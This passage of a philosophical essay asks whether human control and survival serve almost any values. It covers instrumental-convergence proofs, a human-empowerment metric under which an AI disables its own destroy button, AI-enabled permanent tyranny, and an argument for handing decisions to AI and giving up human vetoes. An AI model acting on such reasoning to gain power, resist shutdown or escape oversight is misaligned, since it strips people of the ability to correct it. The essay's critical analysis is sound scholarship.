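But power is only partly rivalrous. Bales distinguishes power *over* other people from the power *to* do things. Whenever one party dominates another, somebody loses, but a researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich and powerful while also enabling patients to do more. Similarly, an AI system that invented a better way of mining could gain resources without taking any from people, though it might also find it easier to take over people's existing mines.

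Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives an example of power without rivalry, in which friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that if any of them suggested different toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend could bring about any possible pizza, and in this sense each has absolute power. But if they wanted different things and stopped deferring, one of them could be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others could not prevent it.

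How much one person's control limits another's depends on what each is trying to control. A monk can decide when to pray without restricting an entrepreneur, and accurate public information helps both of them get what they want. But the world's most capable AI system either goes into service next month or it doesn't, so people who disagree about that can't all get their way. The same is true of many of the most important decisions about AI.

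Control differs from survival as a candidate for common ground mainly because people with different values want it for different people. A monk and an entrepreneur who want humanity to survive want the same thing, but the monk has a reason to want power for the monks, and the entrepreneur has a reason to want personal power. Together, these reasons don't give each of them a reason to share control equally. Almost everybody does have a reason to stop somebody else from taking all of it, since very few people can expect to be the dictator. Equal shares are a sensible compromise between people in that position, even if each would prefer to have full control. However, the dictator's own aims provide no reason to accept the compromise.

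### The formal case that power is useful

The most careful arguments that power serves almost any goal come from research on AI risk. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that AI systems with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping options open. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. They fear that an AI system might take power from humans to pursue a goal that has nothing to do with humans. The same reasoning suggests that losing power to such a system would make it harder for people to get what they want, whatever that is.

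In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind, which Thorstad restates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). An agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. In one example, it can shut down, which leaves it in the same state for ever, or enter one of two rooms and move around in it. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Turner and colleagues take a set of rewards and shuffle them among the states in every possible way. Shutting down is best only when a large reward lands on that one state, and each room has several states where one could land, so most shuffles favour avoiding shutdown. More generally, suppose one choice leads to a region that contains a copy of everything in the region a second choice leads to, and neither region can be reached in any other way. They proved that at least as many shuffles then favour the first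 choice as the second.

That theorem applies to agents that add up rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. In Tarsney's more general framework, an agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Each strategy gives every outcome some probability, and the agent's power is the range of probability distributions it could bring about. Tarsney represents the agent's goals with a randomly drawn utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is by the agent's standards. The draw must favour no outcome in advance, exclude no pattern of utilities, and have zero chance of making the agent indifferent between all outcomes.

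Tarsney then defines three grades of convergence. An instrumental goal is *weakly* convergent if a random agent choosing between more and less of it is at least as likely to choose more. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose more, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses more with probability 1.

Whether the preference for power is strictly or absolutely convergent depends on how one compares two positions. If one position lets an agent do everything the other does and something else besides, the preference for it is strictly convergent but not absolutely convergent, because the extra option may be useless to a particular agent, as a licence to open a casino would be to a monk. The preference is absolutely convergent if, whatever the agent could achieve in the smaller position, the larger one lets it shift a little more probability from any outcome to any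 other, because anyone who prefers one outcome to another can use the difference. Money comes close to meeting this condition, since it slightly improves a person's chances at almost anything.

Tarsney also allows comparisons between positions that give power over different outcomes, by relabelling the outcomes as Turner and colleagues did. These results are weaker, because a position that is larger only after relabelling may be no more attractive to a random agent than the smaller one, unless it is larger in every direction.

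An agent's own survival fits this scheme. Once an agent is destroyed, it cannot influence anything, so only one distribution of outcomes remains. If it survives, it could usually produce the same distribution by doing nothing, and it also has other options.

### Why power does not rank every option

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can be even a weakly convergent goal. The proof uses two kinds of power that suit different people. Suppose there are ten possible futures. A *veto* lets a person rule out one future, which leaves each of the other nine with a 1 in 9 chance. A *boost* lets a person raise one future's chance to 3 in 12, which leaves each of the others with a 1 in 12 chance.

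| | With the veto | With the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who finds nine futures excellent and one terrible | 100% chance of an excellent future | 92% |
| Someone who finds one future excellent and nine worthless | 11% chance of the excellent future | 25% |

The first person should choose the veto, and the second should choose the boost. No definition of power lets us predict the choice unless we know which sort of person is choosing.

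People who want to protect human control face the same choice. A treaty might let each country block AI projects it considers dangerous, or give each country more influence over the leading projects' goals. People who think most futures would be good and only a few disastrous should prefer the power to block, while those who think nearly all futures would waste most of what is possible should prefer influence over goals. The two groups can agree that human control is valuable and still disagree about which treaty gives them more of what they need. This problem differs from the index problem because it arises even when there is only one good to measure.

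Tarsney notes that the incompleteness matters less for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever the agent wants. The formal case for power is therefore strongest where one agent's power leaves the least for others, as in a dictatorship.

### Thorstad's criticism

Thorstad points out that statements of instrumental convergence often conflate the claim that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals with the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Showing that AI is likely to cause an existential catastrophe requires the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to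 disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad argues that neither informal arguments nor the theorem of Turner and colleagues establishes this stronger claim.

His main criticism barely weakens the case for human control, because that case needs only the first claim, and control can be useful even to people who never seek it. But the bank robbery example shows that little follows from usefulness alone, since a person can admit that more control would serve all their aims and still refuse to deceive or imprison anyone to get it.

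Two of Thorstad's objections to the theorem are more awkward. The first concerns shuffling rewards. Shuffling the values of someone who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her could produce a preference for robbery, but it does not follow that this person could easily have had that preference. What holds for most *possible* goals may be poor evidence about the goals that agents actually have, whether they are people or AI systems. The claim that control is a primary good concerns the conceptions of the good that people actually hold, and some people value obedience. The monk has vowed to obey an abbot and may regard giving up control as part of a holy life. He still has reason to want his order to be free from outside interference, and to have been free to take the vow himself, but we learn this from knowing about monks rather than from counting possible utility functions.

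The other objection is about how options are counted. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only do things like count sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles favour going there and never leaving. Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then the danger from AI would be easy to remove. They could instead reply that a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, but then the number of states would no longer show what agents will do.

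A government could build a Dreamland by giving people ten thousand television channels and taking away their vote. People would have many more options but lose control over anything important. Explaining why this is a bad exchange requires saying which options matter, and that requires some knowledge of what people care about.

### From one agent to humanity

These results are about single agents, and applying them to humanity requires several assumptions that are often false.

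These arguments assume one set of goals, but humanity has billions, and people can use their power to block one another. Two countries that could each build a safe AI system alone might sabotage each other so thoroughly that neither succeeds. Another option never makes a single rational agent worse off, because it can ignore the option, but giving eight billion people the means to engineer a deadly virus is dangerous even if nearly all of them ignore it.

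Tarsney also assumes that agents are certain their goals will stay the same and that they will keep choosing well. Neither assumption holds for humanity over several generations. A conservative who expects people a century from now to abandon everything worth keeping may want to leave them *less* control, like a parent writing a will with strict conditions.

The agents in the model care only about final outcomes, not how they come about. Tarsney acknowledges that real agents might dislike seeking power, which would prevent absolute convergence. People might also value deciding for themselves even when the result is worse. This would strengthen the case for control, though by giving it final value as well as instrumental value.

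Gaining extra power usually means giving something up. Tarsney accepts that most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so one option will rarely contain everything another offers. A country that keeps humans in charge of its electricity grid retains an ability it might need later, but it may have more blackouts in the meantime.

### An illustration: when is survival better than extinction?

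Tarsney's point about an agent's survival does not carry over directly to humanity. A dead agent has only one distribution of outcomes left, but so does a population that survives and can influence nothing. Because power is the same in both cases, whether extinction is worse than this kind of survival depends on the outcome each would bring.

The following illustration uses a deliberately simple model. Suppose there are *n* possible futures in which humanity survives and one in which it dies out. A person ranks all *n* + 1 of them from best to worst, and every order is equally likely. If people can choose among the *n* surviving futures, this person will prefer survival unless extinction comes first in the ranking. That happens in 1 out of every *n* + 1 rankings, so survival wins in

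*n* ÷ (*n* + 1)

of them. With nine surviving futures to choose from, survival wins in 90 per cent of rankings, and with 99 in 99 per cent. But if something else has already settled which of the *n* futures will occur, the person is comparing only two outcomes, and survival wins in half of the rankings however large *n* is.

In this model, survival is useful for almost every set of values only because people can control what happens afterwards. Without control, survival is as likely to be worse than extinction as better. Even a little control helps a lot. A choice between two futures raises the chance that survival is better from 50 to 67 per cent, and a choice among four raises it to 80 per cent. Going from 99 futures to 999 adds less than one percentage point.

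Most real people would rank extinction near the bottom of possible futures, perhaps because they think most human lives are worth living or because they value humanity for its own sake. These are good reasons to prefer survival, but they depend on what a person values. Ranking futures at random removes them to isolate the reason that is supposed to hold whatever a person values.

The model also shows the effect of rivalry. If a dictator chooses among nine surviving futures, the dictator prefers the result to extinction in 90 per cent of rankings, but somebody with unrelated values prefers it in only 50 per cent. If ten people with unrelated values drew lots for the right to choose, each would have a 1 in 10 chance of becoming the dictator and would prefer the result to extinction in 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 50 = 54 per cent of cases, so an equal chance of total control is worth little more than no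 control. If each of the ten could choose for their own community, and the communities left one another alone, the figure would be 90 per cent for everybody.

People who are not in charge do better when their values overlap with the ruler's. A ruler who wants roughly what they want will usually choose something they prefer to extinction. The same would be true of a benevolent AI system, so the model cannot show whether people would need control under one.

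### A measure of human power

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose that AI systems aim to increase human power and spread it fairly. The AI system would estimate how well each person could achieve a wide variety of goals they might have, rather than try to guess what people want.

The measure expresses one person's power in bits. Someone who can be sure of reaching any one of *k* goals has log₂ *k* bits, so a choice between two goals gives 1 bit, a choice among eight gives 3, and no choice gives 0. Goals that a person might fail to reach count for less. With the setting that Heitzig and Potham favour, a goal with a 50 per cent chance of success counts as a quarter of a goal. A choice between two coin tosses that offer four different prizes in total therefore counts as 4 × ¼ = 1 goal, or 0 bits. The estimates also allow for human error,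 so a list of options too long for anyone to use would reduce a person's power.

To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives extra weight to those with the least. When the parameter for aversion to inequality is 1, and *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on are each person's bits, the formula is

score = −log₂(2^(−*b*₁) + 2^(−*b*₂) + …).

Two people with 3 bits each score −log₂(⅛ + ⅛) = 2. If one has 6 bits and the other 0, the total is the same, but the score is −log₂(1/64 + 1), or about −0.02. Giving the powerful person more bits hardly raises the score, because it only shrinks the 1/64 term, which is already tiny. This makes precise the idea that a dictator's control is a poor substitute for everyone else's.

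*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version, explains why the parameter is set to 1. If two people each have a single choice between two goals, no increase in one person's power can compensate for taking away the other's last choice. But this protection weakens with more than two people. Suppose three people have 1 bit of power each. If one of them loses everything and the other two rise to 3 bits, the sum inside the logarithm falls from 1.5 to 1.25, so the score improves. The parameter would have to be about 33 to protect one person's last choice against any gain to the rest of a population of 8 billion.

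The 2025 paper also reports a small experiment in a simulated grid, where a locked door kept a human out of one part. In all five training runs, the AI agent learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without being told where the human wanted to go. The result is encouraging, but the experiment is very far from a test on a society whose members want incompatible things.

The measure concerns control over outcomes, and an AI system that maximised it might reduce people's control over the system itself. Heitzig and Potham analyse a case in which an AI system can disable its pause button and its destroy button. In most versions, it disables only the destroy button, because losing the system permanently would leave people less able to achieve their goals. If the system overestimated its own usefulness, people could be unable to get rid of it.

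The measure has the same weakness that Dreamland illustrates. Someone who can choose any of 64 flavours of ice cream has 6 bits, twice as many as someone who can choose among eight constitutions. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of possible goals may distort the results if it divides some goals more finely than others. Under their definition, people can also get credit for goals that would be achieved anyway, which Chin and colleagues would not count as control.

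The measure is even less reliable as a guide to survival. Heitzig and Potham expect an AI system that follows it to protect people from harm, since injury and death reduce what people can do. But they do not say how the formula should treat the dead. Their model has a fixed set of humans, which suggests that the dead stay in the sum. If one of two people with 3 bits each dies and stays in the sum with 0 bits, the score falls from 2 to about −0.17, as it should. If the dead person drops out, the score rises from 2 to 3, because one fewer person's weakness counts against it. If everybody died and dropped out, the sum would be zero and the score infinitely high.

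Keeping the dead in the sum prevents that absurdity, but adding future people still does not in itself raise the score. A group of two people with 3 bits each scores 2, while a group of eight such people scores 0. Every birth lowers the score unless the child makes others more powerful, even if the child will have as much control over life as anyone else. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics to arise when people apply the measure on a very large scale. One such problem is that an AI system maximising this score might do nothing to prevent the infertile world that Scheffler describes.

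## Surviving into a permanently bad future

Humanity could avoid extinction and still end up in a future that almost nobody would have chosen and nobody can change. Survival is useful to the monk, the socialist and the entrepreneur partly because it gives people time to pursue their aims and correct mistakes. It loses this advantage once the future can no longer be changed, as the random rankings of futures showed.

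A permanently bad future is locked in. Toby Ord calls key aspects of a civilisation locked in when they have become almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, define lock-in by predictability, so that a feature of the world becomes locked in when its long-run form, previously quite uncertain, is narrowed to far fewer possibilities. They accept that this also covers a society that could still change its mind but has thought so carefully that it probably won't. Such a society has lost nothing by becoming predictable, so Ord's definition is better for judging what survival is worth.

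### Why past tyrannies ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan attributes the end of the twentieth century's totalitarian regimes to changes made by later leaders rather than to popular revolt. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was very secure even while millions of their subjects starved. Among their successors, Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng moved China towards free markets, and Gorbachev began reforms that ended with the collapse of the Soviet Union.

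Caplan thinks the successors changed course mainly because freer countries existed. Senior officials could see that people there were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime could shut out the rest of the world, but it would then fall behind its neighbours, who might eventually overwhelm it. A world government that turned totalitarian would have neither problem, because its officials would have nothing to compare it with and no rival could overtake it.

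Caplan therefore thinks better surveillance would do little to prolong such a regime, since the people who threaten it are secret sceptics inside the ruling party. He worries more about brain scans that could expose these sceptics, drugs or genetic selection that could make people docile, and medicine that could keep a dictator alive. But Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg that found the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. This suggests that most dictators lose power for other reasons. Loyal soldiers and officials would probably help a dictator more than a longer life.

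### How AI could make a regime permanent

AI could supply the loyalty that rulers can't count on from people. Every ruler so far has needed people to fight, collect taxes and grow food, and these people can mutiny or go on strike. Finnveden and colleagues consider a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. A regime with enough obedient AGI would no longer depend on its subjects' cooperation.

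To last, the regime would have to preserve its goals. It could store AI minds that understood those goals and consult them when new problems arose, whereas later readers of a written constitution have to guess what its drafters would have thought. Digital error correction would keep copies of these minds accurate, and storing them in many places would protect them from local disasters.

The regime would also have to stop its AI systems from changing their goals as they learned about the world. It could regularly reset them to a tested state, have less experienced copies supervise the others, and settle hard cases by a majority vote among copies. If some argument kept making the systems' goals unstable, the regime could forbid them to study it. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy or all technological progress.

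Finally, it would need to defeat its enemies. A regime that already dominated the world's economy and armed forces could assign an AI system to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely. They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid but are less sure that anyone could rule out every source of drift in the AI systems' goals.

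They also assume that somebody has learned to make AI reliably obedient. Otherwise, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge. Progress in controlling AI therefore makes an AI takeover less likely, but it also gives a would-be dictator the most important tool for staying in power.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. AI systems can move across borders, they may develop in ways their owners cannot predict, and secret police cannot threaten them into confessing. A state that automated its economy would also have many more redundant and disaffected citizens. These are serious problems for a regime that does not fully control its AI systems. But disaffected citizens could do little against a regime with dependable AI soldiers, so the disagreement is largely about whether anyone will make AI obedient. Even if a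 regime lost control of its AI systems, power would not necessarily return to the public.

Lock-in could begin in a democracy. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different kinds of government and finds that the features that help authoritarianism do not depend on the type of regime. These features include centralised personal data, weak oversight and merged administrative and military systems, and they do not require especially advanced AI. The paper shows how AI can weaken accountability, but not that the damage would be permanent.

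Even people with good intentions could lock in flawed values. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that advanced AI might let people make binding commitments that last indefinitely, and that the constitution of a world government could survive for an extremely long time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of AI systems trained in the 1960s. Many people at the time would not have noticed the systems' moral defects. If governments had given the systems the power to enforce their values, people today might still be living under those values.

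Some lock-in may be desirable, since people might want to make certain human rights permanent. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every change except those from sources its members endorsed, such as voting or moral reflection. This would protect people's ability to correct mistakes against anyone who wanted to take it away.

### The option-value argument

People who are unsure whether the human future will be good can still have a reason to prevent extinction. Extinction is irreversible, whereas survival has option value because it lets people learn more before they decide what to do. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* states this argument in order to criticise it. In the argument's simplest form, later generations could always end humanity if they concluded that its continued existence was a mistake. More plausibly, they would reform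 their society, and survival keeps that option open too.

The argument requires later people to be able to change course, to know what needs changing, and to want to change it. A population ruled by a dictator with obedient AI would not be able to change course. People who could vote freely might still not know what was wrong. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) points out that most people since the invention of agriculture have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or similar wrongs, and that often even the victims did not see these as wrong. Others might know that their society caused great suffering and not care, or might have engineered their children to be satisfied with it.

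Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the future will be worth 100 and a 60 per cent chance that it will be worth −100, with extinction worth 0. If nobody can change anything, survival is worth 40 − 60 = −20. Now suppose that people in the bad future have a probability *q* of turning it into one worth 0. Survival is then worth

40 − 60 × (1 − *q*) = 60*q* − 20,

which is positive if *q* is greater than one third. If they could repair the future completely, so that it was worth 100, *q* would need to be only greater than one sixth. But a 90 per cent chance that they are able to act, a 50 per cent chance that they then know what to do, and a 50 per cent chance that they then want to do it make *q* only 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 22 per cent.

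*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* objects that people in dystopias are unlikely to have the ability or motivation to change course. In the example, suppose people could change course in every good future and in a tenth of the bad ones. Then *q* would be only 10 per cent, even though people could change course in 46 per cent of all futures. The objection is convincing for tyrannies but less so for honest mistakes, because a free society that treats animals or AI systems badly may later discover and correct its error, as many societies did with slavery. So most of the option value of survival depends on human control lasting too.

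### A good future that could have been far better

A future that nobody corrects could still be good, but far worse than it could have been. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill argues that more value may be at stake in improving the futures in which humanity survives than in making survival more likely. His model multiplies two numbers, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-term catastrophe that would leave the future with roughly no value. Flourishing is how good the future would be if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, as a share of the best feasible future.

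MacAskill's illustrative numbers, which are close to his own views, are 80 per cent for Surviving and 10 per cent for Flourishing. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent of the best feasible value. Ending the risk of not surviving would raise it to 1 × 0.1, or 10 per cent, a gain of 2 points. Perfecting the future without reducing the risk would raise it to 0.8 × 1, or 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points. The second gain is 36 times the first, and the ratio grows quickly as survival becomes more likely and the expected future gets worse:

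| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from ending the risk | Gain from perfecting the future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

In this model, Surviving means avoiding both extinction and permanent disempowerment. Humanity would therefore gain the 2 points by avoiding both, and nearly all of the loss occurs in futures where people are alive and AI systems have not taken over. MacAskill counts preventing a small group of humans from seizing power as work on Flourishing, so the argument that everyone should have a share in control belongs mostly under Flourishing.

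*No Easy Eutopia* argues that even a world that seems ideal could lose most of the value available, so the 10 per cent figure may not be as pessimistic as it seems. The paper describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people, with no war and almost no suffering. Such a world might still mistreat conscious digital beings, for example, or settle only one solar system when it could have filled galaxies with flourishing lives.

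To illustrate how a single flaw could matter so much, Forethought treats the value of the future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A future that scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on a fifth has an average score of 0.82, but the product is only 0.1. If five independent factors are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the expected product is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent of the maximum. If the factors were added instead, one bad score could reduce the total by at most a fifth of its maximum. The multiplicative model does not fit the view that happiness is very valuable even without diversity.

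The scale also has a demanding interpretation. A future is worth less than 10 per cent of the best feasible one if having it for certain would be worse than a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. Many people would refuse that gamble if the certain future was decent, and by this definition they should score that future at 10 per cent or more. If they put Flourishing at 60 per cent, ending the risk would gain 12 points and perfecting the future would gain 32.

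MacAskill considers the strongest argument against his view to be doubts about tractability, meaning how much progress people can make on a problem. These doubts are why he ranks Flourishing roughly level with Surviving and not clearly above it. Nobody can choose to gain all 72 points. A project that removed a tenth of the risk of not surviving would gain 0.2 points, as much as one that raised Flourishing from 10 to 10.25 per cent. A government might have some idea how to attempt the first, for instance by securing laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. It is much less clear how anyone would attempt the second.

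People also disagree about which direction is better. The monk, the socialist and the entrepreneur could work together on the 2 points, but each might see the others' perfect future as a serious mistake. MacAskill's viatopia is meant to let them cooperate on keeping good futures within reach, so some work on Flourishing can be common ground too. But in the model, agreeing to protect survival and prevent disempowerment could leave most of what matters undecided.

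### A worthless future

A future could also be no better than extinction. It might contain nothing that a particular person values, or its goods and evils might cancel out. *No Easy Eutopia* describes a world full of "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no real autonomy or growth. Someone who thinks only experience matters would be delighted with it, while someone who values knowledge and friendship might see almost nothing worth having. If every later generation abandoned religion, the monk might find the future empty and the entrepreneur might find it excellent.

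A future can score near zero on MacAskill's scale without being worthless in this sense. Forethought estimates that 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. Billions of people living contentedly on Earth would score even lower, though they might have every reason to be glad that humanity had survived. The scale is of little use to someone who cares mainly about people now alive, because all their lives together count for almost nothing on it.

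### Futures worse than extinction

Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, and he warns against treating tyranny as a lesser danger just because it leaves survivors. The Khmer Rouge had the highest death rate of any totalitarian regime, but 75 per cent of Cambodians were still alive after three years of its rule.

In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2023) calls survival "a kind of gamble". He thinks that any minimally plausible moral view must prefer extinction if a high enough proportion of future lives would be horrible. The expected value of survival can be negative even when most possible futures are good. If nine futures out of ten are worth 10 and the other is worth −100, survival is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 on average, so reducing the risk of extinction would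 do harm.

Whether human survival is good or bad overall depends on ethics as well as forecasts. Humans have sharply reduced the numbers of wild animals. If those animals have lives worth living, this decline counts against humanity on a view that adds up everyone's welfare. On critical-level views, a life is an improvement only if its welfare is above some positive threshold. Most wild animals probably fall below that threshold, so on these views the decline counts in humanity's favour.

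One common belief seems to support extinction directly. Many people think that creating a miserable life makes the world worse but creating a happy one does not make it better. If humanity continues, some future people will be miserable, and on this belief the happiness of the rest cannot make up for it. Mogensen replies that the argument wrongly assumes that something bad plus something neutral must be bad overall. Compare three outcomes:

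| | Afryea's welfare | Beom-seok's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | does not exist |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

Adding Beom-seok's worthwhile life is neutral, so B is not worse than A. C is better than B because it has more welfare and shares it equally, so C cannot be worse than A either. C differs from A only by a loss to Afryea and a neutral addition, so the addition must have kept the loss from making C worse than A. People who hold the belief can therefore deny that a few miserable lives make survival bad. But neutral additions can also keep gains from making an outcome better, so it is hard for people who hold the belief to argue that survival is good.

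Frick holds that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake, but Mogensen doubts that this view avoids these calculations, because the case for conserving valuable things applies to things that are valuable on the whole. If the human future would contain so much suffering that its total value was negative, that would be strong evidence that humanity is not valuable on the whole.

Being cautious about risk can also make extinction preferable to survival. In a model by Richard Pettigrew, survival will most likely lead to a mediocre future, but it also brings a tiny chance of a long and happy one and a chance one hundredth as large of an equally long and miserable one. Survival has a higher expected value than extinction. But suppose a cautious person ranks the outcomes from worst to best and squares the probability of doing at least as well as each. A 1 in 100,000 chance of the happy future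 then counts as 1 in 10 billion, while the chance of the miserable future counts roughly double, so this person should prefer extinction.

Mogensen objects that the model treats extinction as safe, even though a misaligned AI system might wipe out humanity and then do something terrible. Extinction is also not a safe outcome if life elsewhere might already contain vast happiness or vast suffering, because the total value is then uncertain whatever humans do. When Mogensen adds a 20 per cent chance of each to the model, even extremely cautious people prefer survival. The argument from caution is therefore fragile, since changing an assumption about life elsewhere can reverse its conclusion.

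### How much of survival's value remains

The best defence of survival is that a permanently bad future may be unlikely, or that people can prevent it without giving up good futures. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate foreign competition, internal resistance and social change. No totalitarian state has come close to doing this. Finnveden and colleagues add that perhaps almost nobody would want to create an institution they could not later change themselves.

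Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000 at 5 per cent. The estimate fell to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and rose to 25 per cent if it fell to one. The table treats these figures as chances of a permanent tyranny and shows how bad it would have to be, compared with how good the other futures were, to cancel the value of survival:

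| Caplan's assumption | Chance of tyranny | How bad tyranny must be to cancel survival's value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of countries does not fall | 0.1% | 999 times as bad as the other futures are good |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 19 times |
| Number of countries falls to one | 25% | 3 times |

These are rough guesses from 2008, and Caplan discussed AI only in a footnote, where he doubted that any country could keep a breakthrough to itself long enough to take over the world. Obedient AI would solve the succession problem that he thought had undone earlier tyrannies, so a current estimate should probably be higher. Even a 25 per cent chance of permanent tyranny would leave survival with half its value if tyranny is only as bad as the other futures are good. Someone who thinks that extreme suffering is hundreds of times worse than ordinary happiness is good could conclude that survival is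 bad on balance even at 5 per cent.

Preventing a terrible future can help such a person more than extinction would, because extinction also destroys every good future. In the example with nine good futures and one terrible one, lowering the chance of the terrible future from 10 to 2 per cent raises the value of survival from −1 to 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8. Caplan recommends keeping many independent governments and watching closely how they use new technologies. Companies could also refuse to build AI systems that are secretly loyal to one person. None of these measures requires anyone to accept a higher risk of extinction for its own sake.

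The defence is weaker when one policy affects both dangers. A world government might reduce the risk of extinction, but if Caplan is right, it would also make a lasting tyranny far more likely. The art lover who would welcome a lower risk of extinction on its own could reasonably vote against the policy.

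## Whether trustworthy AI could replace human control

A world government of humans could become a tyranny, but perhaps a wise and benevolent AI system would govern without becoming a tyrant. This possibility challenges the argument that human control is valuable as a means to other ends. If AI stewardship, meaning rule by AI systems on people's behalf, served the aims of the monk, the socialist and the entrepreneur better than they could themselves, they would not seem to need control. The argument for human survival does not face the same challenge, because a monastery would still need human monks even if an AI system managed its accounts.

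### The case for a handoff

The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that humans should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions. Evolution shaped human character without regard to morality, whereas developers can aim to make AI systems honest and compassionate, so AI could become far more virtuous than people. It will probably also be more intelligent, which will matter for problems such as dividing the resources of space without a wasteful race. It will also be faster, which will matter if new technology forces governments to make hard decisions in quick succession. Bentham's Bulldog suspects that they would already prefer the decisions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job.

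The systems in charge should be able to change their moral views through reflection, because every past society has made terrible moral mistakes and ours probably does too. If there are objective moral truths, the systems should look for them and act on them. If there are none, they should act like a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to the share of humans who would accept it after careful thought. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on this compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of one run on the correct values, and that the world people would produce by default would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise.

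On these guesses, continued human rule is worth less than 1 on a scale where the best outcome is worth 100. Someone who cared only about expected value, and who thought a failed handoff would be worth 0, should then accept one with a 1 per cent chance of reaching the best outcome. Bentham's Bulldog does not recommend anything so reckless. A misaligned system could produce something much worse than nothing, and people who wait can still hand over power later. Before AI systems take over most critical decisions, Bentham's Bulldog would want:

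- strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims, for example from their conduct when they have a real chance to misbehave;
- skill at moral philosophy, which professional philosophers could help to judge;
- willingness to revise their values and not lock them in;
- stable preferences that change only for good reasons;
- intelligence far beyond that of humans;
- a record of good decisions at lower stakes, such as running a company, followed by a period in which people make the most important decisions in consultation with AI.

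A handoff would still disenfranchise humanity. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already leave most decisions to representatives, that few people object to excluding children from elections, and that democratic participation may matter only because it leads to good decisions. Humans could also keep the solar system and let AI systems decide how to use everything beyond it. Most future beings may be digital minds, conscious beings that exist in computers, and there could be billions of them for every human. If humans neglected the interests of these minds, that exclusion would be much worse than losing a vote.

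The comparisons with representatives and children are weak, because voters can dismiss a representative at the next election and children get the vote when they grow up. The argument about digital minds is more serious, but it mainly supports protecting them, which a human government could do by law, as governments protect children now. People could also decide not to create billions of digital minds for every human. The solar-system compromise would suit the monk and most other people, whose plans do not extend to other stars. But it would last only as long as the systems controlling the rest of the galaxy chose to honour it.

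### Control as insurance

Bentham's Bulldog also considers a hybrid in which AI systems advise and humans keep a veto, and compares it to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. If the AI system is usually right when it disagrees with people, the veto will usually do harm.

A veto can be worth having even if it usually does harm, just as most people who insure their houses against fire never make a claim. Suppose a human veto costs 2 units of value if the system is trustworthy, because people sometimes block good decisions, and saves 100 units if it is not. If *p* is the probability that the system is trustworthy, the veto is worth keeping when

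(1 − *p*) × 100 > *p* × 2,

so people should give it up only if they are more than 98 per cent sure of the system. If the veto cost 50 units instead of 2, being 67 per cent sure would be enough. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much harm human interference does, which Bentham's Bulldog thinks is enormous.

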